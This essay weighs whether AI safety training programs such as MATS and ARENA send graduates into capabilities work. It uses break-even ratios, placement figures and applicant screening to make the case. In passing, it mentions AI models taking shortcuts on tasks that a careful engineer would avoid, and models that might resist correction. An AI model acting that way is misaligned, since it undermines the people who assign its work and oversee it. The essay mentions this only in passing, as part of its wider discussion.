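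Ellen replies to this kind of reasoning that staff at every leading lab can point to a less careful rival. One expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours called it extremely irresponsible to act on the view that friendly companies should speed up. Another would support capabilities work at a large lab only for someone who noticeably improved trust between the labs and with the public. As a rough threshold, this expert suggested a 1% reduction, achieved without deception, in one lab's estimate of the chance that another would betray it. Few people, and hardly any recent graduates, could tell whether they had met that threshold.

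A separate defense of capabilities work is that faster progress now might mean slower, safer progress later. If companies hold back while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, they might later advance suddenly, leaving little time to study systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. Ellen objected that the supply doesn't grow independently of the labs, whose demand for chips leads manufacturers to produce more. If so, holding back would slow both AI progress and the growth in computing power, and the later jump would be smaller.

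Safety staff may help a company's reputation more than anyone else does. Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. This is a benefit if the company deserves its reputation, but otherwise a respected safety researcher could do harm just by joining, however good their research. Carlsmith accepted that joining Anthropic might signal more trust in the company than was justified, and wrote his essay partly to make the limits of his trust clear.

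### Would someone else take the job?

80,000 Hours is not very convinced by the common replaceability defense of capabilities jobs, which holds that labs have so many applicants that someone equally good would do the work anyway. Labs usually offer a job to the person they expect to do it best, so the next candidate would probably have done somewhat less. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talented people, in which case an extra candidate may add to the workforce instead of displacing anyone. Many people would also think it wrong to do harmful work even if someone else were certain to do it.

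The commenter on Ellen's post argued that if safety-minded people refuse lab jobs, their replacements will on average be less skilled and care less about safety, making the labs' workforce more careless. They concluded that it is probably good for safety-minded people to take capabilities jobs as well as safety jobs.

On a capabilities team, the two parts of that comparison favor opposite decisions. A less skilled replacement would advance capabilities more slowly, which is better for safety. Ellen made this point in preferring that less talented people join the labs. The commenter's conclusion therefore holds only if the safety-minded engineer's influence does more good than their extra progress on capabilities does harm, and the evidence for such influence is weak for junior staff. On a safety team, greater skill and greater concern both favor taking the job. 80,000 Hours considers many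 of these roles hard to fill, which would make the right person less replaceable, although junior applicants are more plentiful than senior ones.

The impact of product jobs varies more. If a company can easily find another competent recruiter or accountant, taking the job does little harm and brings little benefit beyond the salary. An exceptional salesperson or fundraiser is harder to replace and could bring in money that pays for a lot of capabilities work.

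Ellen also objected to treating these choices one at a time. If organizations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending lab jobs and said why, a whole community might come to see the work as harmful and try to restrict it. One engineer turning down an offer barely affects a lab, but hundreds refusing publicly might affect its recruitment and reputation. But a boycott would also remove the employees most likely to object to a dangerous decision, and nobody knows whether enough people would join to slow a lab down.

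### Pay, colleagues and changes of view

All the arguments for joining a lab to improve safety depend on the person continuing to care about safety. One expert in 80,000 Hours' survey would not be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends there, came to admire the systems, and ended up believing that the risks were overblown. This could happen without the person ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Another respondent had noticed that people at labs tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected that motivated reasoning and a wish to fit in explained much of this.

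Pay can have a similar effect. Labs pay high salaries and often reward people for staying, at least for the first few years. Some employees find that this keeps them from leaving when they think they should. The bias can also begin before someone joins. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that it is very convenient to discover that the most helpful thing you can do is work for a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. He wants anyone who reaches that conclusion to have a concrete plan and a reason it has to happen at a lab.

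But people who see the technology up close may also change their minds for good reasons, such as learning that some of their fears were wrong or that others were too mild. Carlsmith therefore declined to promise never to move closer to Anthropic's views. Carlsmith took other precautions, such as planning to stay in touch with people who disagree and arranging personal finances to withstand leaving the company or a collapse in its share price. Before joining, Carlsmith also agreed with Anthropic that it would approve only writing about work done there, leaving Carlsmith free to publish personal views on other subjects, including AI.

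Carlsmith has published his opinions for many years, which makes it easier to notice if his views shift. Most program graduates have no such record, and some will start at a lab before they have worked out what they think. They could copy his simpler precautions, such as keeping friends outside the company and saving enough to quit. One of the experts favored taking a capabilities job to gain skills only if the person kept socializing with people worried about AI risk and kept reading about the subject.

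Shares in the company are a harder problem. In the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, one person hoped that Carlsmith in particular would not take any, because it might someday matter that the public could see Carlsmith had no conflict of interest. Someone replied that a warning can be more credible from a person who stands to lose money by giving it, but still thought that having no stake was better for communicating with the public.

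It is hard to know how common such changes of view are. A lab's staff would grow less worried over time if the job changed people's minds, but also if worried people kept leaving, as many did at OpenAI. Researchers couldn't distinguish these explanations by surveying only current employees. They would have to ask people about AI risk before they joined and again some years later, including those who had left.

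## How many capabilities hires would outweigh the safety hires?

According to the most recent MATS figure, eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. Whether that is a good result depends on how much harm one capabilities hire does compared with the good done by eight safety hires, and on how many of the nine got their jobs because of the program.

Suppose a program's alumni include S people in safety jobs and C in capabilities jobs. The program caused a share a of the safety hires and a share b of the capabilities hires, so it added S × a people to safety and C × b to capabilities. If each added safety worker does an amount of good v, and each added capabilities worker an amount of harm h, the program does more good than harm when

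S × a × v > C × b × h

Dividing both sides by S × a × h gives

v / h > (C × b) / (S × a)

The left side is the break-even ratio, the number of added capabilities workers whose harm would cancel the benefit of one added safety worker. The right side is the number of capabilities workers the program actually adds for each safety worker. The table shows this calculation for 100 alumni, of whom 80 went into safety and 10 into capabilities.

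| Assumptions | Added to safety | Added to capabilities | Break-even ratio must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.5 | 40 | 5 | 0.125 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 0.625 |
| a = b = 0.5, with half the safety hires recounted as capabilities | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.5, with the same recount | 4 | 25 | 6.25 |

In the first row the shares cancel out, so the answer would still be 0.125 if the program had caused only 5% of each kind of hire. The second row describes a program that caused half of its capabilities hires but whose safety alumni were mostly heading for the field already, as seems to have been true of AI Safety Camp. The third row is for someone who thinks that half of what alumni call safety work mainly improves products. This assumption is harsh, since it gives those 40 people no credit for safety.

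The last row combines the two pessimistic assumptions, and their effects multiply. It also assumes that the program caused half of the 40 recounted hires. If the program caused only a tenth of them, the same share as for the other safety hires, the threshold falls from 6.25 to 2.25.

Nobody has good estimates of a and b for any of these programs. The programs could even be better than the table allows. If a program draws more people out of capabilities work than it sends in, the right side is negative, and the program helps no matter how little each safety worker achieves.

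### The weights people have proposed

In its 2023 reply to critics, MATS estimated that one additional median fellow working on safety was worth five to ten additional median capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation that hardly affect the risk from AI, and that safety has more easy discoveries left to make. MATS considered it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers. At the low end of its estimate, five who owed their jobs to MATS would offset the work of one additional safety researcher.

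A month later, a university organizer who had helped set up MIT's AI safety group suggested a ratio of "maybe >10:1, not sure". The estimate appears in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), which compares recruiting for AI safety with recruiting for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The organizer reasoned that excitement about very general AI was already so high that a few more capabilities researchers would add little. But they also thought that writing about alignment and recruiting for it had sped up capabilities in the past, perhaps by more than it had helped alignment.

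In the comments, one person guessed that university safety groups contributed about one median capabilities researcher for every 20 median safety researchers, but didn't trust their own numbers. Another said they would be surprised if the ratio were even as low as one to ten, and pointed out that most of the effect comes years after a student joins a group. A third had heard MATS fellows say, half-jokingly, that they would have to work in capabilities if they couldn't find a safety job.

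The highest proposed break-even ratio comes from the comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that also gave the eight-to-one figure. Its writer, presumably from MATS, put the ratio at "probably closer to 1:100", or 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, "though I think 1:10 isn't crazy". The writer began with "I now think", which suggests a revision of the 2023 figure, but gave no reason for an increase of ten times or more.

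The reasons MATS gave in 2023 support a ratio above one, but they depend heavily on the word "median". Critics worry about alumni who are good enough for a frontier lab to hire, and someone on a lab's pretraining team could do many times the median harm.

The same reply also compares capabilities researchers with the median safety researcher, who may not achieve much either. One participant in the 2026 discussion thought most current alignment work was useless, but said the same of most work in any field. If a few people on each side do nearly all the good or harm, the ratio between the medians is a poor guide to the total.

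The argument for a high ratio is stronger now than it was in 2023, because companies have put so much money and talent into AI that one additional capable engineer makes a smaller proportional difference. Safety has grown too, but from a much lower base. One commenter on the essay guessed that half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI systems' research ability. That would make new safety researchers less valuable, but new capabilities researchers would presumably have the same problem, so it isn't clear which way the ratio would move.

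### From ten to one to seven to one

A commenter on the same essay argued that MATS would be worthwhile even if half its fellows went into capabilities. The commenter imagined a field with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If MATS added 500 people to each side, the totals would be 10,500 and 1,500, a ratio of 7 to 1, which the commenter called "much better".

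The arithmetic is correct, but the field would also have 5% more capabilities researchers, so powerful AI would presumably arrive sooner. The ratio might matter anyway. If capabilities progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, and powerful AI is five years away without MATS, 1,000 safety researchers would complete 5,000 researcher-years before it arrives. With MATS, AI would arrive after about 4.76 years, nearly three months earlier, but 1,500 safety researchers would have completed about 7,140 researcher-years by then, or 43% more.

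Under these assumptions, the amount of safety research done before powerful AI arrives depends on the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers. A program that adds people to both sides therefore helps if its own ratio is higher than the field's, so the break-even ratio is the field's present ratio. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* proposed this rule as a reasonable first guess and estimated that there are about 20 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher.

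However, the rule has strange consequences. In the invented field, MATS could send 500 people to safety and 4,999 to capabilities, and the ratio would still improve very slightly. But the capabilities workforce would grow by half, and powerful AI would arrive in three years and four months instead of five years, a trade that hardly anyone who worries about AI risk would accept.

The rule leaves out the value of time itself. Some research has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the last. An alignment researcher illustrated this with a problem that needs 1,000 researcher-years of work. Many people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 are split into four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If powerful AI is 26 years away, a program that brings it forward by two years guarantees failure by leaving only 24, even if its graduates do all 900 years of shareable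 work. Laws and international agreements also take time to negotiate, and more safety researchers may not speed them up much.

However, extra capabilities researchers may bring powerful AI forward by less than the calculation assumed. Soon after ChatGPT's release, an early developer of learning from human feedback guessed that 10% more people in capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and progress depends heavily on computing power. If so, the 500 extra people would bring powerful AI forward by less than a month.

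That guess can also yield the 2026 figure of 100, though the comment doesn't make this argument. If 1% more capabilities researchers add only 0.3% to progress, a present ratio of 10 to 1 implies a break-even ratio of 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33, and a present ratio of 30 to 1 implies 100. But crowding could also affect safety research, where experienced mentors are scarce. If 1% more safety researchers also add only 0.3% to safety research, the two effects cancel and the break-even ratio returns to 10 or 30.

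### How much safety research is still needed

A model from well before the first training programs leads to a much stricter standard. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) asks how much capabilities research is acceptable as a by-product of a safety project. ("FAI" stands for friendly AI, an older term for AI that shares human values.) The paper assumes that building a general AI takes a further amount of research, G, and making it safe takes a further amount, F. If the world completes G before F, the result is an unsafe AI.

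In one of Gooen and Shovelain's examples, F is 2,000 units and G is 200, so the world needs ten units of safety research for every unit of capabilities research. They concluded that a project with a lower ratio does net harm, because later research has to make up the shortfall. If safety and capabilities workers produce equal amounts of research, the break-even point is 0.1 capabilities hires per safety hire. Even the most favorable case in the first table, at 0.125, would then be slightly harmful, and sending 500 people to each side would be much worse.

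One method compares a program with the research the world is doing now, and the other with the research it still needs. Which method is right depends on what everyone else does later. Suppose the rest of the world keeps doing one unit of safety research for every ten units of capabilities research. Each unit of capabilities research that a program adds brings the deadline closer, so the rest of the world does a tenth of a unit less safety research before then. A program that adds one unit to each side therefore increases safety research by 0.9 units. But by the deadline the world will have done only 20 of the 2,000 units of safety research it needs, and a modest program can't change the outcome.

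Suppose the world starts taking safety much more seriously and does about ten units of safety research for each unit of capabilities research. The outcome is close enough that a program could change it. But each unit added to capabilities means losing ten units of safety research, so an even split between safety and capabilities hires does a lot of harm. A commenter on a later version of the present-ratio rule made essentially the same point, saying that people who think humanity may only just solve alignment, after a late turn toward safety, should be more cautious about adding to capabilities.

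This is a serious objection to ratios of 10 or 100, but it depends on the values of F and G, which Gooen and Shovelain did not try to estimate. One reader of their paper instead expected that working out how to make a general AI safe would take less work than building one, which would put the break-even ratio above one. Another participant in the discussion called the sharp deadline the paper's most controversial and "hopefully false" assumption. If developers have years to study and correct a general AI after building it, reaching G first would not necessarily be a disaster. Labs have so far found and fixed many faults in models they had already built, though none of those models could seriously resist correction.

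The next table compares the proposed ratios with the four cases worked out at the start.

| Source | Break-even ratio | Cases in which the program would help |
|---|---|---|
| Gooen and Shovelain, worked example | 0.1 | None |
| MATS, 2023 | 5 to 10 | The first three, and the fourth if the ratio is above 6.25 |
| *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* | Perhaps over 10 | All four |
| Commenter who used the present ratio | About 20 | All four |
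| MATS alumni comment, 2026 | About 100 | All four |

The largest of these numbers is a thousand times the smallest, although the 0.1 comes from an illustration, not an estimate. None is based on data. If the break-even ratio is 10 or more, a program with MATS's placement record would do net harm only if its results were far worse than in any of the four cases. Critics who accept the placement figures therefore need to argue that the ratio is close to one or lower, or that the calculation leaves out something important.

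### Safety work that may not last

Comparing the numbers of hires may overlook the possibility that much safety research might not help with the systems that matter most. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* distinguished alignment methods that work on current models from methods that would keep working as AI becomes much more capable than people. The first kind makes today's models reliable enough to sell and to be given more responsibility. If those methods then fail on more powerful models, they may have brought the dangerous stage sooner without making it safer.

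The commenter no longer believed the most extreme version of this, that such work is mostly harmful, but still worried that companies might always give AI slightly more power than current methods can handle. They also thought better engineering wouldn't settle what to ask of a system far more intelligent than its users. In their view, most of MATS was too focused on keeping near-term systems aligned to make the necessary effort on that question, though they acknowledged that this focus might not be a mistake.

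*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, an essay from about April 2023, makes a similar criticism of RLHF. It argues that RLHF improves alignment, but mostly the kind a company needs to sell a product, and much less the kind needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. The essay still favors getting cautious people into AI companies. It predicts that most of them will look for a project that helps safety much more than capabilities, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to justify to their friends. It expects people who have many ideas and are willing to drop the bad ones to do better.

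This objection reduces v, the value of an added safety worker. If half of the safety hires produce nothing of lasting use, the average value halves and the break-even ratio falls from 10 to 5, or from 100 to 50. Counting those same people as capabilities workers would have a larger effect, because it would also add to the harm. The program would fail regardless of how few alumni went into capabilities only if the average safety hire did harm, and few people in these discussions claim that. Against the objection, the commenter thought that the only way to reach lasting methods might be to keep today's methods reliably ahead of what companies ask AI to do, which takes people working on current models.

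### Founders

A headcount is also misleading when one person has far more effect than the rest. Suppose one of the ten capabilities workers in the first table starts a company that does as much harm as 200 ordinary capabilities workers. The ten now count as 209, and if a and b are equal, the program needs a break-even ratio above 2.6 instead of 0.125. If one of the 80 safety workers also starts an organization that does the work of 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2, so two of the 90 careers have together raised it about tenfold.

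On the safety side, Apollo Research's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, said in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that MATS gave him time to develop a research agenda and a place to find his first colleagues. But such evidence is easier to find for successes. Asya Bergal, who wrote the essay and makes capacity-building grants at Coefficient Giving, chose its testimonials from people she thought were doing valuable work, and acknowledged that they were somewhat cherry-picked.

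The largest possible harm would be the founding of the frontier labs. A commenter on Bergal's essay argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted from efforts to get people to work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). The commenter wrote that if the labs count, capacity-building "has probably been strongly net negative to date", but was unsure whether they should count.

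Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts harms this broadly has to count benefits just as broadly. The same efforts produced a community with a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and one of the few places people can turn to for ideas about what to do. Habryka thought this might outweigh the acceleration the three companies caused, but also found it "pretty plausible" that capacity-building had done more harm than good so far.

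Another participant agreed with Habryka's reasoning but was more optimistic. They doubted that a world without these efforts would have gained much useful time. They thought it would have faced the same risks later, but more blindly and with less time to prepare once the danger became clear. They also expected much less acceleration in the future than in the past, because so many people with no particular interest in catastrophic risk now work on AI.

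Habryka's demand for consistent accounting is fair, and it applies equally to defenders who credit capacity-building with the whole field of AI safety. But most of this history is irrelevant to a program such as MATS, because all three companies existed before its first cohort and closing it would not undo their founding. The relevant question is whether its future alumni might start something comparable.

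A separate discussion gives some reason to doubt that acceleration is now mostly in the past. One person argued that safety researchers had sped up AI because they were among the few people who took very general AI seriously, and that this is no longer unusual. Someone replied that most machine-learning researchers talk about general AI only because it has become socially acceptable, and that people who think for themselves about where AI is going still drive much of the progress, by working out what comes next and then often building it. They thought Anthropic had caught up with older rivals partly because its staff took ideas such as self-improving AI more seriously. Safety programs look for people who think hard about advanced AI, so if the reply is right, graduates who go into capabilities could be unusually effective at it.

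### Mechanize and the direction of incentives

Habryka proposed judging capacity-building programs without counting hires, by asking whether they mostly send people to places where the incentives favor building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or to positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening and to be accurate about it. Habryka expected some programs to be extremely good for the world and others extremely bad, and thought the bad ones undermined what the good ones had achieved. Asked how to tell them apart, Habryka offered this test only as the best short answer and said that no single sentence could sort them reliably.

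An organizer can apply the test before anyone graduates, which is an advantage over the formula. The test would count against sending fellows to frontier labs, even for safety jobs, and in favor of sending them to independent evaluators or research groups. But people don't always stay where a program sends them, as a recent case from a research group shows.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and aims to give others accurate information. It isn't a training program, but *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists it among the larger organizations doing technical or policy work on AI safety. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch in 2022, announced a startup called Mechanize. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes its goal as the "full automation of all work". Besiroglu's co-founders at Mechanize, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett,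 had also worked at Epoch. According to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025), Besiroglu told an audience in San Francisco that they wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", and the company began with software engineering.

The announcement drew heavy criticism, some of it from people who feared for Epoch's reputation. One of Epoch's directors said sarcastically that it was just what they had wanted for their birthday, as Arab Times reported in *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025). Mechanize has since grown to about 35 people. Its staff design tasks for AI models. Much like people who test models for safety, they have to predict how a model will read its instructions and where it will take shortcuts that a careful engineer wouldn't.

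A 2024 placement count that treated Epoch as a safety organization would have counted all three Mechanize founders as working in safety. A count a year later would have moved them to capabilities, and neither count would include the 30 or so people they have hired since. Mechanize is far smaller than a frontier lab, and some of its staff would no doubt have done similar work elsewhere. The founders may also never have thought of their work at Epoch as safety work. But their jobs there would have passed Habryka's test, so a program that places people well by that standard can still lose a few of them to capabilities, and those few may hire others to do capabilities work.

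## Can programs select people who will stay in safety work?

Although a program can't decide where its graduates work, it can choose whom to train, and ARENA and MATS both try to admit people who want to work on safety. If they could do this reliably, it would matter much less that safety and capabilities work need the same skills, because few graduates would want to use those skills outside safety.

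### Who hears about a program and who gets in

The two main selection criteria for ARENA's summer 2026 bootcamp were, in order, applicants' likelihood of pursuing AI safety "rather than general AI development" and their technical aptitude, especially in Python programming. ARENA advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board, in established AI safety channels and through its own mailing list so that most people who saw the advertisement would already know something about the field. Even so, 571 people applied, compared with about 370 for its January bootcamp.

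Applicants went through a written form, a coding test and an interview. ARENA reports 30 offers in one place and 35 in another. The higher number fits better, since eight people could not come and 27 started. There was about one place for every 16 applicants.

A coding test doesn't measure intent, so ARENA has to judge that from the application form, the interview and what people have already done, though it doesn't explain how. Of the 26 who finished, eight had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships, and six had secured full-time safety jobs before the course began. These people are a safe choice by ARENA's first criterion, but the course is also least likely to change their choice of career.

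In its 2023 reply to critics, MATS described several deliberate obstacles for people who only wanted a career in AI. It advertised mostly within the safety community and required fellows to know as much as someone who had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Applicants had to answer complex questions about AI safety, and grants were well below what the median fellow could earn in an industry internship, though well above comparable academic pay. MATS contrasted itself with MLAB, Redwood Research's machine-learning bootcamp, which didn't require the background knowledge. Without that requirement, MLAB could reach strong programmers who had never read about AI risk, some of whom might have come to care about it, but it was also more attractive to people who only wanted the engineering training.

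MATS has since relaxed some of these requirements. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) said its ideal applicant would have course-level knowledge of the field, but encouraged people without it to apply. It had also shortened the first application, which most people could finish in one or two hours. Someone who attended MATS in both 2023 and 2025 had to take an introductory safety course before the first program but not before the second. MATS had begun advertising more widely by summer 2023, when it tried Twitter and a popular AI safety educator's YouTube and TikTok channels. It expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker as a result. These changes help MATS find talented people outside its usual circles, but they also make its selection process a weaker filter for commitment.

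### What the applications ask

MATS tells applicants that it wants people committed to reducing the risks, "not just a general career in AI". For the winter 2027 program, it asked for two answers of about 200 to 600 words, the names of two references and a 20-minute reasoning test. People who wanted to do experimental research then took assessments of research taste and technical skill before mentors reviewed their applications.

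*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes how an applicant who was interested in AI safety but had studied very little of it won a place for autumn 2026 with mentors from OpenAI's safety team. The application essays covered past work and how applicants think about AI safety. The applicant thought they got an interview mainly because their essay for those mentors proposed an experiment in detail. The 25-minute interview mainly tested research taste, through a presentation on a paper and a short discussion of research interests. An essay like that can show that an applicant understands a safety problem, but it is much weaker evidence of which job they will want in two years.

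SPAR, a part-time remote program that pairs people with research mentors, also focuses on applicants' knowledge. It advises them to name specific papers that guide their interests and explain how the results of any experiment they propose would advance AI safety.

The MATS Residency, a separate program for longer projects, asks more directly about applicants' plans. It asks them to explain their work's theory of change, meaning the steps by which it would reduce risk, and to say what they would do if they weren't offered a place. The second question is hard to game because it has no obvious right answer. An applicant who would do the same research anyway seems more committed than one who would take an industry job, but also needs the place less. MATS could also learn from the answers later by checking them against what rejected applicants went on to do.

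Residency applicants who want to start an organization or research program must also describe, where relevant, how they would handle dual-use risks. Reviewers can assess this plan without guessing at applicants' motives, and the requirement addresses the worry that a single founder could do more harm than many ordinary hires.

### Saying the right thing

Applicants can easily find out what to say, partly because the programs publish advice on how to apply. AI models can also write a fluent essay about the dangers of AI. The Residency lets applicants use AI tools if they disclose it, and asks that the application reflect their own thinking.

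A requirement separates committed people from uncommitted ones only if it is a greater burden for the uncommitted. Writing an essay takes either kind of applicant a few hours. Spending a year on poorly paid safety research is a much better sign of commitment, because someone who only wanted a good job in AI would probably have found a quicker way to get one. But this sign becomes less reliable as safety programs become a good way to get such a job. One critic of MATS argued that its falling acceptance rate is not reassuring, because as the program becomes more prestigious, more people will apply for the sake of their careers, and they will be better at looking committed.

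To illustrate how much a screen might achieve, suppose 20% of a program's technically qualified applicants would eventually go into capabilities work and the rest would stay in safety.

| Screen | Future safety workers who pass | Future capabilities workers who pass | Capabilities share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Moderate | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Strict | 50% | 20% | 9% |
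| Strict, but easy to fake | 50% | 50% | 20% |

The strict screen more than halves the share who go into capabilities, but it also turns away half of the people the program wants. That loss is acceptable for a program with 16 applicants for every place, unless the people it wrongly rejects include the best researchers. If future capabilities workers learn to give the right answers as often as everyone else, the program still rejects half of the future safety workers without reducing the share who go into capabilities.

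Honest applicants can also change their minds. ARENA chose participants for its summer 2026 bootcamp partly because they seemed likely to pursue safety work, but some were still making up their minds when they arrived. Their average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 out of ten before the bootcamp to 8.7 five weeks later. Eighteen of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly, and four called the change significant.

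On average, this group moved toward safety. ARENA accepts that the course may put other people off, and would consider that equally useful. It may well help those participants avoid an unsuitable career, but critics worry about graduates who leave with new machine-learning skills and no wish to work on safety. If five weeks can change people's plans this much, several years at a lab, with its pay and colleagues, could presumably change them more.

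### The ratings of 60 junior researchers

Experienced people find it hard to predict how junior researchers will turn out, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (Lawrence Chan, 2023) reports the ratings of 60 junior researchers that Thomas-Walters cites. An anonymous senior researcher had listed people they met before 2021, including these 60, who were junior and already motivated by AI safety. The researcher rated how promising each person had seemed at the time and how promising they seemed now, often after searching online for what they had done since.

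The average rating rose by only 0.05, so the researcher had been neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, so if they roughly followed a bell curve, nearly half of the 60 ratings would have moved by more than a point. That is a lot given that most ratings fell between 5 and 8 out of ten. The people who had seemed most promising usually held steady or slipped slightly, while those with low ratings varied more and tended to improve.

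The researcher didn't take the numbers too seriously, having reconstructed the first set of ratings from memory. Knowing how people had turned out may have made those early impressions look more accurate than they were. On the other hand, the impressions came from meetings, while a program can also use tests, references and written work.

The ratings also measure promise, not intent. All 60 people already cared about AI safety, and the researcher described a promising person as someone likely to be hired by a safety organization, a category that included OpenAI and DeepMind. A person who joined OpenAI for safety work and later moved to pretraining could have met that standard. The data therefore don't measure how well anyone predicts who will stay in safety, and they support pessimism about such predictions only indirectly. Still, intent is probably harder to predict than ability, because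 ability leaves evidence such as code and papers. Chan lists motivation to do research among the qualities that are hard to evaluate in an applicant, and motivation to do one kind of research instead of another must be at least as hard to evaluate.

Technical tests are sometimes wrong too. Beth Barnes thought she had probably missed MLAB's usual standard on its coding test, and a stricter program would have rejected her. MLAB accepted her, and she went on to found METR, one of the main organizations that test frontier models.

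### Low pay as a filter

Low pay should put off people who mainly want money, without the program having to judge applicants' motives. MATS now relies on this less: for winter 2027, it offered fellows $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 the previous autumn (MATS, 2026). That is still less than half of what Anthropic pays its fellows, though MATS's free housing in Berkeley or London narrows the gap.

How much a fellow gives up depends on their alternatives. An engineer at a large technology company would take a big pay cut to attend MATS. The applicant who wrote about the autumn program gave up a place on a master's course, so any stipend may have been an improvement. Low pay therefore does little to deter a student who sees a safety fellowship as a quick way into a frontier lab, and such students may be the people a program most wants to identify.

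It also keeps out committed people who can't afford to come. Someone who has to pay rent at home or support children may not be able to spend five weeks at ARENA without a stipend, though someone with savings can. ARENA attributed the eight withdrawals from its summer 2026 bootcamp to personal circumstances, but didn't say whether these included money. People's willingness to work for little depends partly on their wealth, as it did for some of the MATS alumni who would have come unpaid.

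Low pay during a program might even make capabilities work more tempting afterward. A fellow who has used up their savings has more reason to accept the highest-paying offer and less time to wait for a safety job.

### Should programs screen for belief?

Some critics want MATS to test whether applicants understand and share its concern about AI. Oliver Habryka said that at the end of a MATS program, half of the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all". MATS disputed this. The person who attended in both 2023 and 2025 thought Habryka's claim was "somewhat true", although most of the fellows they knew were very concerned about the risk. The same person proposed a test, taken without the internet or a language model, with questions such as why reinforcement learning might produce a system that seeks power.

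One objection was that people can do excellent safety work without believing in existential risk, for example by building good software for alignment researchers. A critic of MATS replied that someone who didn't care about the risk would simply take the highest-paying job, and that job would not be building those tools. The objector answered that people also work out of curiosity or pride in what they make. The critic thought that building more powerful AI would satisfy those motives more easily. The critic added that an early-career program cannot control its graduates, so selecting and cultivating motivation is its best way to influence what they do.

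The critic's reply is the stronger argument about where graduates end up, because the objector's example shows only that an indifferent person can do useful work during the program. The objector later accepted that mentors may think mainly about finishing their own projects, and that MATS might need to balance this by choosing people for their long-term value. MATS has acknowledged that more and more of its mentors care mainly about research ability, and sees this as an advantage.

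Caring about the risk doesn't reliably keep people out of capabilities work. A program that selected applicants who believe AI is dangerous would have admitted the founders of Anthropic and the DeepMind founder who had warned about very general AI. Someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic may conclude that a careful company should build it first, while a skeptic may have no interest in building it.

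A belief test could also make the field worse at noticing its own mistakes. MATS said in 2023 that it had responded to complaints about newcomers deferring too readily by inviting speakers with opposing views and telling fellows to "download but don't defer". This meant learning how their mentors think without simply adopting their views. Admitting only people who already agree would work against this. A MATS mentor had a different reservation, and preferred technical researchers who badly want to understand how intelligence works to those who care about existential risk. That preference might produce better science, but the same curiosity could easily lead someone to a capabilities team.

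A test of understanding would exclude fewer useful skeptics than a test of agreement. Some of the proposed questions asked why something smarter than people would be very dangerous "or why not", so a well-informed skeptic could pass. Someone who had only memorized the usual conclusions might struggle to explain the other side. But applicants could prepare for these questions too, and the objector expected them to be easy to game.

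### Nobody has published the comparison

None of these programs appears to have published a comparison of applicants' intent at admission with their later careers. ARENA's report comes closest. At the end of the summer 2026 bootcamp, 25 of 26 participants had a safety job lined up, were applying for one or planned to apply, and the other intended to work on the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity. These are still mostly plans, and participants reported them to the program that had selected them partly for having such plans.

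In winter 2023–24, mentors at MATS rated fellows' commitment to reducing AI risk during the program. The median score was eight out of ten, and 85% of fellows scored at least six. The other 15% scored five or lower, even though MATS had selected them. A five meant that the fellow was partly motivated but might switch focus entirely "if it became too personally inconvenient".

A critic pointed out that many of the mentors worked at frontier labs or closely with them, so they might not see a fellow's wish to join one as a warning sign. MATS replied that lab mentors had given lower ratings, averaging 7.3 compared with 8.0 from other mentors. Of the fellows who scored five or less, 63% had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of the rest. MATS thought this was probably both because lab mentors were more discerning and because they attracted less committed fellows. The critic found the second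 explanation much more likely, which would mean that the fellows least committed to safety also tended to have the best connections at the labs.

Nearly three years later, MATS could check whether the low scorers among those fellows went into capabilities work more often than the others. One cohort, with only about nine low scorers, would be too small to give a clear answer, but MATS could combine several. It can't answer the question from its overall placement figures. MATS now says that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in alignment, transparency and security, down from the 80% it reported for alumni from before 2025. The drop could mean that its selection has become worse, but the newest alumni have also had less time to find jobs.

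To test its screening, a program would need to score each applicant's intent when they apply, then record their job some years later. Looking only at admitted applicants would understate how well the scores worked, because nearly everyone with a low score would be missing. The comparison should therefore include rejected applicants, some of whom will have gone into safety or capabilities work without the program's help.

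## What have organizers and funders done about the criticism?

Programs have mostly tried to keep graduates in safety by helping them find safety work, and have done little to discourage other jobs. This makes sense if people join capabilities teams mainly because they can't find safety jobs, but it does less to keep graduates who could work in either field and prefer capabilities work.

### Help after the program

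In its 2023 reply to critics, MATS said that two months is sometimes too short to show who is promising, so it let some fellows stay for another four. By summer 2025, MATS was offering selected fellows an extension of six to 12 months. That gives them more time to finish research and look for a safety job before they need other work.

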